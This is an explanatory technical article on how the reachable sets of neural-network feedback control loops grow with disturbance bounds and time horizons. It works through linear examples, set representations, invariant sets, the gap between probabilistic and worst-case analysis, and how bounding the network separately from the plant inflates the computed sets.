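# How reachable sets of neural feedback loops grow with disturbance bounds and time horizons

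## Neural feedback loops, disturbances and reachable sets

A neural feedback loop, also called a "neural network control system" or "neural feedback system", is a control system in which a neural network repeatedly reads the state of a physical process and chooses the next control input. The process, called the plant, may be a car, a drone, a spacecraft or a pendulum. The networks usually come from reinforcement learning or from imitating a slower conventional controller, and they often do well in tests. But each test covers only one starting point and one sequence of disturbances, such as wind gusts, and no finite number of tests covers every case. Reachability analysis tries to cover them all by using a program to track the whole set of states the system might be in and check that this set stays clear of anything unsafe.

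The computed reachable set tends to grow, often past the edge of the safe region within a few steps. Some of that growth can be real, because disturbances could push the system that far. The rest comes from how the program stores and updates the set.

### One turn of the loop

Adaptive cruise control is a convenient example. It is one of the benchmarks in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a controller with five layers of 20 neurons. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own velocity, the distance to the car ahead and the relative velocity. Its output is an acceleration command. Every 0.1 seconds the same four things happen:

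1. Sensors measure the state.
2. The network turns the measurement into a control input.
3. The system holds that input constant for one control period.
4. The plant moves according to its physics, and the next measurement starts the cycle again.

Whether the control input is held between network updates can change the verification result. One competing tool, immrax, models the network as acting continuously. On a pendulum benchmark that three other tools proved safe with the input held, immrax found a run that misses the required region. Both results can be correct because they concern different feedback loops.

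In symbols, one turn of the loop is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))) + w(k).

Here x(k) is the state at the start of period k, π is the network (with any scaling of its inputs and outputs), and f gives the state an undisturbed plant would reach at the end of the period. The last term, w(k), is the disturbance, which includes wind, friction that the model leaves out, and any error in f. The analysis assumes only that w(k) lies in a bounded disturbance set W. In the simplest case, each component of w(k) lies between −ε and ε, where ε is the half-width.

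The units of ε depend on how the disturbance enters the model. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) includes the disturbance in the rate of change, which is multiplied by the time step, so a disturbance bounded by 0.5 moves the state by at most 0.05 in a 0.1-second step. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021), sensor noise corrupts the measurement before the network receives it, so the error passes through π before it reaches the plant.

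A disturbance set does not assign probabilities to its values. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, points out that the disturbance can therefore alternate between its extremes at any frequency, which is often unrealistic and can make the analysis too pessimistic. A disturbance that may change at every step can also stay constant, so its reachable set is at least as large as that of an unknown constant from the same interval. The ARCH-COMP unicycle benchmark, for example, has an error term bounded by ±0.0001, which the tool JuliaReach models as an unknown constant.

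### The true reachable set

Let X₀ be the set of allowed initial states. The true reachable set R(k) follows by recursion:

R(0) = X₀,
R(k+1) = { f(x, π(x)) + w : x in R(k), w in W }.

R(k) is exact, so every state in it can be reached from some allowed initial state under some allowed sequence of disturbances. Maler compares computing these sets to exhaustive breadth-first simulation, which advances all trajectories together one step at a time, whereas ordinary simulation finishes one trajectory before starting the next.

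In a simple example with one state variable, the plant is x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where u is the control input, and the network has learned to output u = −0.5x. The closed loop is then x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k). If the initial set is [−1, 1] and ε = 0.1, then R(1) = [−0.6, 0.6] and R(2) = [−0.4, 0.4]. The reachable set shrinks over these two steps because the controller contracts it more than the disturbance widens it.

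Computing R(k) exactly may not be possible for realistic loops. Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021), in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, explain that for many types of system no algorithm can decide in finitely many steps whether the system reaches a given state, although in some cases the question becomes decidable over a finite horizon (a fixed number of control steps). Exact computation can fail even for a single step. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove that no finite combination of polynomial inequalities describes the graph over an interval of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that many networks use. A program that stores sets in polynomial form can therefore enclose this graph but never match it.

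Tools therefore compute an over-approximation: a set C(k) that is guaranteed to contain R(k) and is usually larger. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, give the scheme that most of them follow. In each control period the tool

- encloses every output the network could produce on C(k),
- encloses every motion of the plant under those held inputs, and
- takes the enclosure at the end of the period as C(k+1).

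The guarantee holds at every step by induction. C(0) contains R(0). If C(k) contains R(k), then a step that encloses every successor of C(k) also encloses every successor of R(k), so C(k+1) contains R(k+1). Errors also persist from step to step, because the tool cannot distinguish the reachable states in C(k) from the spurious ones and must propagate both.

### Verified, falsified, unknown

A specification typically consists of states to avoid, a goal to reach, or both. A tool reports "verified" when its computed sets contain no unsafe states throughout the horizon and, if there is a goal, the final set lies inside it. Since the true sets lie inside the computed ones, the real loop then meets the specification.

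A "falsified" result instead requires one concrete run that violates the specification. In its ARCH-COMP entry, CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, begins most benchmarks with random simulations. If a run violates the specification, CORA repeats it with set-based computation, because ordinary simulation is only approximate. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a similar sequence for a general-purpose network verifier. The verifier first searches for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with quick bounds. If those bounds are too loose, it splits the input region into smaller cells and bounds each one.

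The verdict is "unknown" when the time budget runs out before the verifier proves the loop safe or unsafe. Xie and Alanwar write that this verdict "carries no information", which is right about the system itself, because the verdict can mean either that the search missed an unsafe run or that the enclosure was too loose to prove a safe loop safe.

An over-approximation that leaves the safe region therefore does not prove that the system is unsafe, because the states outside may all be spurious. If the *true* reachable set leaves the safe region, the danger is real, because some allowed run goes there. In the 2026 competition, some tools verified systems for which others returned "unknown". JuliaReach returned "unknown" on a quadrotor benchmark that CORA verified in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a tool built around a network verifier, also verified it after splitting the initial set into 1,024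 cells. On one double-pendulum controller, CORA returned "unknown", while JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach both verified it.

A spacecraft-docking benchmark remains open. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's reachable set "explodes over time" while the simulated trajectories look stable. The benchmark's equations contain no disturbance term, so disturbances cannot explain the set's growth.

### Four ways to store a set

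A computer needs a finite description of each set, and the choice of description decides which operations are exact.

A **box** gives each state variable its own interval. Boxes take little compute, and shifting or stretching one gives another box. But if a step rotates the box, the tool has to enclose the result in a larger box. Over many steps the added width compounds, which is called the wrapping effect.

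A **zonotope** is a centre c plus a sum of line segments. Each segment has a vector gᵢ, called a generator, and the set consists of all points

c + α₁g₁ + … + αₚgₚ, with every αᵢ between −1 and 1.

The zonotope with centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0) and (1, 1) is a parallelogram with corners (2, 1), (0, 1), (−2, −1) and (0, −1). Its width along an axis is twice the sum of the absolute values of the generators' components on that axis, which gives 4 horizontally and 2 vertically. A linear map turns a zonotope exactly into another zonotope, whose centre and generators are the images of the original centre and generators under the map.

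Adding a disturbance calls for the Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one element from each of two sets:

Y ⊕ Z = { y + z : y in Y, z in Z }.

For intervals, [−1, 1] ⊕ [−0.1, 0.1] = [−1.1, 1.1]. For zonotopes, adding the centres and combining the two lists of generators gives the exact sum. If each coordinate of the parallelogram above may shift by ±0.1, the sum has two extra generators, (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and its widths become 4.2 and 2.2. The list of generators grows at every step until the tool applies order reduction, which replaces the zonotope with a larger one that has fewer generators.

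The Minkowski sum is exact only if the two terms vary independently. A fresh disturbance is independent of the current state, but the control input is not, because the network computes it from that state. In the toy loop, x lies in [−1, 1] and u in [−0.5, 0.5], so their Minkowski sum is [−1.5, 1.5]. But u is always −0.5x, so x + u never leaves [−0.5, 0.5]. The error of treating related quantities as independent is called dependency loss. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, contrast the Minkowski sum with an "exact sum" that avoids this error. Each factor αᵢ carries a label, and the exact sum treats factors with the same label as one quantity. With x = α and u = −0.5α, it returns 0.5α.

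A **polynomial zonotope** also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can represent curved sets such as the piece of a parabola formed by the points (α, α²). An ordinary zonotope cannot represent this set exactly because zonotopes are always convex. Curved sets are useful here because nonlinear plants bend the reachable set. CORA uses a compact version that Kochdumper and Althoff introduced in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019).

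A **Taylor model** is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that bounds the polynomial's error. For instance, sin x lies within 0.0003 of x − x³/6 on [−0.5, 0.5]. In reachability analysis, the polynomial's variables are the initial state and time, so the model encloses a function, not just its range. Wang and colleagues stress that the tool can therefore still relate a late state, approximately, to the initial state it came from. Anything absorbed into the remainder loses that link. Handling polynomials in many variables also takes a lot of computation.

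### Accounting for the width

The width of a computed set, in any chosen direction, splits into three parts:

computed width = width due to the initial set + width due to disturbances + excess width.

The first two parts make up the width of the true reachable set. The excess is everything the computation added.

For a linear loop x(k+1) = Ax(k) + w(k), the split is clean. Unrolling the recursion, as Maler does, gives

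R(k) = AᵏX₀ ⊕ Aᵏ⁻¹W ⊕ … ⊕ AW ⊕ W.

Because the terms are independent and widths add under the Minkowski sum, the total width splits exactly into the initial set's contribution, from the first term, and the disturbances' contribution, from the remaining terms. A ReLU neuron outputs the larger of zero and its input, so a ReLU network is linear up to a constant offset on any region where no neuron switches on or off. With a linear plant, the exact split between initial set and disturbances holds as long as the reachable set stays inside one such region.

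Suppose a crude tool analyzes the toy loop but ignores, at every step, that u depends on x. The true half-width shrinks by half at each step before the disturbance adds 0.1, while the computed half-width grows by half before the same addition.

| Control step | Due to initial set | Due to disturbances | Excess | Computed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 3.20 |
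| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4.20 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 7.10 | 7.70 |

After three steps, the true set is less than a third of its original width, while the computed set has almost quadrupled in width. If the safe region were [−1, 1], this tool would fail to verify the loop at the first step, although the loop never leaves that region.

In a nonlinear loop, the first two parts, due to the initial set and the disturbance, interact. Take x(k+1) = x(k)² + w(k), with initial states in [0, 1] and ε = 0.1. After two steps the true set has width 1.41. The width would be 1.00 without the disturbance, and 0.30 with the disturbance but a single initial state of 0.5. These add up to 1.30. The remaining 0.11 cannot be attributed to either cause alone, because a disturbance's effect depends on the current state. A workable convention is to measure the initial set's share with the disturbance switched off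 and attribute the rest of the true width, here 0.41, to the disturbance. This choice does not affect the excess, which depends only on the true and computed widths.

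## How much the true reachable set grows under a bounded disturbance

The initial set and the disturbances determine the true width of the reachable set, and no correct enclosure can be narrower. A better tool can remove only the excess width in a computed enclosure. For linear loops, a short formula gives the true width exactly.

### One state variable

Take the loop x(k+1) = a·x(k) + w(k) with a ≥ 0, initial states in [−r₀, r₀] and disturbances in [−ε, ε]. Each step multiplies the half-width by a and then adds ε, so r(k+1) = a·r(k) + ε. Repeating this k times gives

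r(k) = aᵏr₀ + ε(1 + a + … + aᵏ⁻¹) = aᵏr₀ + ε(1 − aᵏ)/(1 − a).

When a = 1 the last fraction is undefined, but the sum in the middle is simply k, so r(k) = r₀ + kε. With r₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the half-widths are:

| Control step | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.879 |
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.300 | 5.70 |
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.600 | 1,365 |

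For a < 1, the half-width converges to ε/(1 − a) regardless of the initial set. The limit is 10ε for a = 0.9 and 100ε for a = 0.99, so a loop with slower contraction amplifies disturbances much more. It also takes longer to settle. At a = 0.99, the distance to the limit halves only every 69 steps, so growth looks linear over a short horizon.

For a > 1 it helps to rewrite the formula as

r(k) = aᵏ(r₀ + ε/(a − 1)) − ε/(a − 1).

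The disturbance now acts like extra initial uncertainty, which the loop multiplies along with the rest. In the last column, the extra amount is 0.05, half of r₀. Without the disturbance, the half-width at step 50 would still be 910. With the disturbance but a single initial state, it would be 455. In an unstable loop, either initial uncertainty or a disturbance is enough to make the true reachable set explode.

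### Several state variables

The unrolled sum from the previous section, R(k) = AᵏX₀ ⊕ Aᵏ⁻¹W ⊕ … ⊕ W, also gives exact widths in higher dimensions. Suppose X₀ and W are boxes centred on zero, with half-widths r₀ and ε in every coordinate. If every component of v lies between −ε and ε, the largest possible value of m₁v₁ + … + mₙvₙ is ε(|m₁| + … + |mₙ|). Giving each component size ε and the sign of its coefficient attains this value. The sum of absolute values is the 1-norm, written ‖m‖₁. Applying this to each term of R(k) gives the half-width of coordinate i:

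rᵢ(k) = r₀‖row i of Aᵏ‖₁ + ε Σ_{j<k} ‖row i of Aʲ‖₁.

*Polyhedral Control Design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2024) poses the same problem as a linear program over all initial states and disturbance sequences. This version works for any polytopes (flat-sided bounded sets) and any chosen directions, and each face it produces touches the true set. The computation is manageable for large systems. Maler reports that a prototype handled 1,000 steps of a linear system with 200 state variables within two minutes.

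The eigenvalues of A determine whether the sum converges, but not how wide the set becomes. If they all have absolute value below 1, the powers of A eventually shrink and the widths level off. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) gives a stable loop in which the first state variable accumulates the second. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, and a single variable with a = 0.9 would level off at 10ε, but in the true reachable set of this loop the first variable levels off at 110ε. The initial set's contribution to that variable also rises to 4.26r₀ at step 9 before it decays.

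### The running example

The running example is a loop with two state variables. Each step rotates the state by 45° and shrinks it by a tenth, so the loop's matrix A has rows (0.636, −0.636) and (0.636, 0.636). The loop represents a linear plant whose ReLU network is linear over the region the loop visits, so the exact formula applies. The initial set has r₀ = 0.1 in both coordinates, and the safe region is |xᵢ| ≤ 0.5.

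After an even number of turns the initial square again lies parallel to the axes. After an odd number it stands on a corner and reaches √2 times as far along each axis. The 1-norm of each row of Aʲ is therefore 0.9ʲ for even j and √2 · 0.9ʲ for odd j. The two coordinates have equal half-widths:

| Control step | ε = 0 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.137 | 0.177 |
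| 2 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.322 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.113 | 0.424 |
| 14 | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.484 |
| 15 | 0.029 | 0.124 | 0.502 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.117 | 0.538 |
| limit | 0 | 0.120 | 0.598 |

With ε = 0.01, the half-width peaks at 0.137 after one step, mostly because the square has rotated onto its corner, and then settles near 0.120. It stays well below the safety limit of 0.5, so the loop is safe over any time horizon. With ε = 0.05, the half-width passes 0.5 at step 15. This is a real violation, so no tool, however precise, can verify the loop over 15 steps, and "falsified" is the correct verdict.

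The sign rule produces the run that leaves. To push x₁ as far as possible at step 15, start at the corner (0.1, 0.1) and give each disturbance component the sign of its coefficient in the first row of the matching power of A. In units of ε, the last eight disturbances are then

(1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0),

with a zero wherever the component has no effect on the final x₁. The earlier disturbances follow the same repeating pattern. The run ends with x₁ = 0.502.

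The disturbance rotates by 45° per step, in time with the state, so each step's disturbance adds to the effect of the earlier ones. If the state starts at the origin, this rotating sequence can move a coordinate by 11.96ε, while a constant disturbance moves either coordinate by at most 3.08ε and eventually holds it within 1.86ε. Maler's objection that a disturbance set permits unrealistic oscillation therefore matters here. If the only disturbance is a slowly changing wind, the figure of 0.598 is too pessimistic. Correcting it requires a better model of the wind, because changing the set computation will not help.

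### Where the growth stops

For a stable linear loop, the reachable sets approach a limit

X∞ = W ⊕ AW ⊕ A²W ⊕ …,

which is bounded and does not depend on the initial set. Houska and colleagues identify it as the minimal robust positively invariant set. A set X is robust positively invariant if AX ⊕ W ⊆ X, meaning that once the state is inside X, no allowed disturbance can push it out. X∞ is the smallest set with this property. Trodden (2015), in *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set*, describes it as the set of states that the loop can reach from the origin.

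Safety over an unlimited horizon reduces to a single comparison. *Computation of Maximal Admissible Robust Positive Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (2024) proves that a safe robust invariant set exists if and only if the minimal one fits inside the constraints. In the running example, the minimal set fits when 11.96ε ≤ 0.5, so the largest tolerable ε is about 0.0418. Up to that value, every run from the initial square stays safe forever. At ε = 0.05, shrinking the initial set can delay a violation but not rule it out, because even a run that starts at the origin can leave the safe region at step 18.

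The infinite sum rarely has a closed form. *Polytopic Invariant Set Synthesis* (Malyuta, Janak and Açıkmeşe, 2018) gives an exception. If W is convex and some power Aˢ only scales the state by a factor α between 0 and 1, then dividing the sum of the first s terms by 1 − α gives the whole sum. The running example meets this condition, because eight turns of 45° make a full circle and A⁸ scales the state by 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.430. The sum of the first eight terms has half-width 6.813ε, and dividing by 0.570 gives the limit set, an octagon with half-width 11.96ε.

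*Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set* (Rakovic, Kerrigan and colleagues, 2005) is the standard reference on outer approximations, which are available for other loops. The method in Houska and colleagues' survey is to stop the sum after N terms, find an α < 1 such that AᴺW fits inside αW, and divide the finite sum by 1 − α. The result is always invariant, but it can be much too large. In the running example, N = 5 gives a half-width of 28.9ε, 2.4 times the true one, while N = 15 gives 13.3ε. The loop would seem to tolerate an ε of only 0.017 if judged by the five-term set.

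When a ReLU loop moves between linear regions, a stable matrix in every region does not guarantee a bounded reachable set. Suppose one region has the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and another has the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Either matrix alone sends every state to zero within two steps, but alternating between them doubles the size of some states at every step. *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Kouramas, Raković and colleagues) extends the invariant-set computation to switching systems, but requires the undisturbed system to be stable under every allowed switching.

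A different controller can shrink the true set, but no controller can bring the half-width below ε, because the latest disturbance always arrives after the controller has chosen its input. Limits on the control input further restrict how much a controller can shrink the set. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) scales up the disturbance set of a linear system and derives conditions under which no invariant set remains inside the constraints, whatever the control law. Once the disturbance set is large enough to meet these conditions, neither retraining the network nor replacing the verifier can make the system safe for all time.

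### Nonlinear loops

We can often bound how quickly two runs of a nonlinear loop separate, even though there is no single matrix whose powers give the widths. In continuous time, the loop is dx/dt = g(x) + w, where g includes the network and w has length at most ε. Suppose the distance between any two undisturbed runs grows no faster than eᶜᵗ. If c is negative, the runs converge and the loop is called contracting.

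For smooth g and ordinary Euclidean distance, *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) obtains c from the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of g. At each state it takes half the largest eigenvalue of J + Jᵀ, and c must be at least as large as every value in the region visited. The distance r between a disturbed run and an undisturbed reference run then grows at a rate of at most cr + ε. Integrating gives

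r(t) ≤ eᶜᵗr₀ + ε(eᶜᵗ − 1)/c,

where r₀ is the largest initial distance from the reference run. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the formula for one state variable. The bound levels off at ε/|c| for negative c, grows linearly for c = 0 (where it becomes r₀ + εt) and grows exponentially for positive c.

Sampling the bound every h seconds gives the earlier recursion with a = eᶜʰ and a disturbance of ε(eᶜʰ − 1)/c per step. With a shorter step, a is closer to 1, but the disturbance per step is smaller. For a contracting loop, the limit stays at ε/|c|. Dividing the same ten seconds into more steps does not by itself make the true set grow more.

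*Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese, 2025) proves a version for neural loops in which c may vary over time. The disturbance is the error a network makes when it imitates a slower controller that solves an optimization problem at every state. Both runs start from the same state, so the r₀ term disappears. One experiment set the error bound to 0.19, the largest error reported from training on 99,472 grid points. The resulting sets were tight enough to show which initial sets lead to the origin and which get stuck at the edge of an obstacle. The guarantee holds only if the error between grid points is also at most 0.19.

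The formula gives an upper bound on the size of the true reachable set, so a negative c proves that growth levels off, but a positive c doesn't settle whether it does. The bound can be very loose for several reasons.

- **The choice of distance.** Take the linear system with dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂. Every undisturbed run decays to zero, yet Euclidean distance gives c = 4. After two seconds the bound permits an initial error to grow 2,981-fold, while the true maximum is 2.7-fold. Counting x₂ ten times as heavily in the distance changes c to −0.5.
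- **A single worst-case rate.** If a loop expands at rate 1 for one second and then contracts at rate 1 for nine, a constant c = 1 allows growth by a factor of 22,026. The true factor is at most 0.0003. A time-varying c, as in Ajeyemi and colleagues, avoids this.
- **The shape of the sets.** The bound encloses everything in a ball. In the running example a ball around W has radius √2·ε, and the corresponding discrete-time bound levels off at 14.1ε instead of 11.96ε. Measuring distance by the largest coordinate is much worse, because the multiplier per step becomes 1.27 and the bound explodes, just as it does when a tool boxes the set at each step.

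The bound also requires a rate that holds everywhere the runs might go. This means finding a region that contains the reachable set before using the formula to bound its size, and a region larger than necessary usually makes c larger.

The continuous-time formula also assumes that the network updates its control input continuously. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) explicitly makes this assumption in deriving its accuracy bounds. For a loop that holds its input between updates, the corresponding bound is r(k) ≤ Lᵏr₀ + ε(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1), where one full control period stretches distances by a factor of at most L.

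### Why random simulation understates real growth

Suppose an engineer tests the running example with random disturbances, each component independent and uniform between −ε and ε. Each component has variance ε²/3. Rotation preserves length, so the variance of either coordinate approaches

(ε²/3)(1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = ε²/0.57,

which is a standard deviation of 1.32ε. The worst sequence reaches 11.96ε, nine standard deviations out. In the worst case the contributions add up by absolute value, whereas random contributions mostly cancel.

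With ε = 0.05, the edge of the safe region is 7.5 standard deviations from the origin. The tails of a sum of uniform variables satisfy the standard exponential bound for a normal distribution of the same variance. By that bound, the chance that a given coordinate of a run starting at the origin is outside the safe region at any one step is below 10⁻¹². A million random runs of 1,000 steps each would have less than a 0.2% chance of containing even one violation, whereas the constructed sequence leaves the safe region in 18 steps.

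Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, take this gap as a reason not to use worst-case sets for random noise. They point out that Gaussian noise has no bound at all, so the worst-case reachable set can be the entire space. In *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (2024), Liu, Jafarpour and Chen compare the two kinds of growth directly. For a loop that stretches distances by a factor of at most L per step, their bounds after t steps are the same noise term multiplied by

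- (Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1) in the worst case, and
- √((L²ᵗ − 1)/(L² − 1)) for random noise.

At L = 1 these become t and √t, so after 100 steps the worst-case bound is ten times the random one. The ratio is largest near L = 1. Over a long horizon it tends to 4.4 at L = 0.9, 4.6 at L = 1.1 and only 1.7 at L = 2. The authors write that worst-case analysis is much more conservative, especially when L is close to or above 1, which is true of the absolute gap but not of the ratio when L is well above 1. In a strongly unstable loop, the first few disturbances have much more effect than later ones, and random simulation readily shows the rapid growth. Random simulation is most misleading for loops that are only just stable or only just unstable.

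Set erosion shrinks the safe region by a margin that the random deviations stay within with high probability, then verifies that the noise-free loop stays inside the smaller region. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) calls the region within this margin of the noise-free run a probabilistic tube.

The running example with ε = 0.05 passes such a test. Applying the same tail bound to both coordinates over 1,000 steps gives a margin of 0.365 at 99.9% probability. This margin reduces the safe limit from 0.5 to 0.135, and the noise-free loop never exceeds 0.127. The loop is therefore at least 99.9% likely to stay safe for 1,000 steps, although its true reachable set, which includes the effects of even very unlikely disturbance sequences, leaves the safe region at step 15.

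The probabilistic answer depends on the disturbances being independent from step to step, and many are not. Gusts last for several steps, and an attacker can choose the worst sequence. Less obviously, errors in the plant model depend on the state, so when the state rotates, the error can rotate with it and push in the same direction relative to the state each time. The worst-case width is safer for disturbances like these.

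## How bounding the neural network adds error at every step

In each control period, the tool has to enclose every output the network could produce on the current set. If it keeps only the range of the outputs, it discards how they depend on the state, and this dependency loss can make the computed reachable set wider than necessary. The enclosure is also looser for a wider set, so excess width from one step loosens the enclosure at the next. Both effects can occur without any disturbance.

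### Separating the plant from the controller

For example, the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k) is unstable on its own, but a network that computes exactly u = −0.5x makes the closed loop x(k+1) = 0.7x(k) + w(k). The true half-width of the reachable set therefore follows r(k+1) = 0.7r(k) + ε.

Suppose a tool analyzes the two parts separately. It finds, correctly, that u lies in [−0.5r, 0.5r] and that 1.2x lies in [−1.2r, 1.2r]. It then adds these two intervals and the disturbance, which gives r(k+1) = 1.7r(k) + ε. With r₀ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the half-widths are:

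| Control step | True loop | Plant with no controller | Loop, analyzed separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.130 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 0.066 | 0.166 | 0.316 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.209 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.261 | 0.940 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.323 | 1.608 |

After five steps, the computed set is 36 times as wide as the true reachable set and five times as wide as the set for the same plant with the controller switched off.

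The Minkowski sum is too large here only because its terms are dependent. Its upper end, 1.7r, requires x = r and u = 0.5r at the same time, but the network outputs 0.5r only when x = −r. The sum leaves out this correlation between x and u, which stabilizes the loop.

For a plant that multiplies the state by a and a controller with gain k, the true multiplier is |a + k|, but bounding the plant and controller separately gives |a| + |k|. If the plant is unstable, |a| is above 1, so the computed set keeps growing no matter how good the controller is. Stronger feedback makes it grow faster. In the toy example, a gain of −1.2 cancels the whole state in one step, but the computed multiplier rises to 2.4.

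A stable plant can fail in the same way. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, give an example in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂,
dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u, with u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

The plant is stable even without control, and the feedback makes it settle faster. The task is to find a box |x₁| ≤ ξ₁, |x₂| ≤ ξ₂ that no run ever leaves. Three analyses give different answers:

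- **Separate.** No box passes. At the point (0, ξ₂) the plant pulls x₂ back at rate 2ξ₂, but the analysis must also allow the control input that belongs to (0, −ξ₂), which pushes outward at rate 3ξ₂. The real control input at that point pushes inward.
- **Face by face.** The analysis bounds the controller separately on each face of the box. On the face x₂ = ξ₂ it knows that the term −3x₂ equals −3ξ₂, but it still treats the x₁ in the plant and the x₁ in the controller as unrelated. Every box with ξ₁/ξ₂ between 0.5 and 1.25 passes.
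- **Joint.** Substituting the controller into the plant gives dx₂/dt = −2x₁ − 5x₂, and every box with ξ₁/ξ₂ between 0.5 and 2.5 passes.

The face-by-face method recovers part of the link with little computation, and it works with any network verifier that returns an output range. Jafarpour and colleagues say the separate method treats the controller like an adversary, because it allows the worst control input at every state.

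### How joint linear bounds keep the link

To analyze the two parts jointly, the tool needs a description of how the output depends on the state. Everett and colleagues use CROWN, an algorithm that bounds a network above and below by linear functions. Given a set X of inputs, it returns matrices and vectors such that

Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in X.

For a linear plant x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w(k), the tool then finds the largest possible value of each coordinate of the next state in three steps:

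1. It picks one bound for each control input. If the plant multiplies that input by a positive number, it uses the upper function, and otherwise the lower one.
2. It substitutes the chosen bounds into the plant equation and collects the terms in x. If all the coefficients are positive, this gives (A + BΨ)x + Bα plus the largest disturbance.
3. It maximizes this expression over all x in the current set. If the set is a box, the sum of absolute values gives the answer directly, and otherwise a linear program does.

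The tool finds the smallest value the same way, with the bounds swapped. It combines the state's effect through the plant with its effect through the controller before looking for the worst state, so effects of +1.2x and −0.5x can partly cancel.

Real networks are not linear, so some error remains. Suppose CROWN returns −0.5x − δ ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + δ for the toy loop. The joint half-width is then 0.7r + δ + ε, and the separate one is larger by r, at 1.7r + δ + ε. In the joint formula, δ acts like an additional disturbance. The network's deviation from −0.5x is a fixed function of the state, but the bounds limit only its size, so the tool has to allow any value within ±δ at every step.

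In *ReachNN*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019) approximate the network by a polynomial in the state, rather than a linear function, plus an error interval, and pass the result to a Taylor-model tool for the plant. They call plain intervals "0-order sets" and argue that closed loops need higher-order ones. They use Bernstein polynomials, which are built by sampling the network on a grid, so the method works for any network whose output changes at a bounded rate. The polynomial keeps the dependence on the state, but the error interval, like δ, does not.

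### The double-integrator comparison

Everett and colleagues measured the effect of these choices in 2021. Their plant is a double integrator, a standard test system in which the control input is an acceleration:

x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + x₂(k) + 0.5u(k),
x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) + u(k).

The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, trained on 2,420 examples from a slower optimization-based controller. All six methods analyze the same plant and network for five steps, with no noise.

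The error compares the computed set with the smallest axis-aligned box around states simulated from many starting points. It is the area of the set divided by the area of the box, minus 1. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 means the set has twice the area of the box. Because there are two state variables, the square root of the area ratio gives a typical ratio of widths, added as the fourth column below.

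| Method | Plant and network | Final error | Width ratio | Runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separate | 654,556 | 809 | 0.023 |
| CL-SG-IBP | separate | 70,218 | 265 | 0.888 |
| Reach-LP | joint | 1,590 | 40 | 0.017 |
| Reach-SDP | joint | 207 | 14 | 42.57 |
| Reach-LP, 16 cells | joint, split | 34 | 5.9 | 0.263 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | joint, split | 12 | 3.6 | 670.26 |

The most informative comparison is between CL-CROWN and Reach-LP. Both bound the network with CROWN and take about 0.02 seconds, but they differ in whether they combine the bounds with the plant before maximizing. Combining them first cuts the error by a factor of 412, or about 20 in width. Some of this improvement is indirect, because narrower sets also lead to tighter CROWN bounds at later steps.

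A better bound on the output range helps much less. CL-SG-IBP uses simulation to guide how it splits the network's inputs, which gives a tighter range. Its error is one-ninth of CL-CROWN's but 44 times Reach-LP's. Even a perfect range would be inadequate for this plant. The second equation adds u to x₂, so under separate analysis the width of x₂ grows by the full width of the control range at every step and can never shrink.

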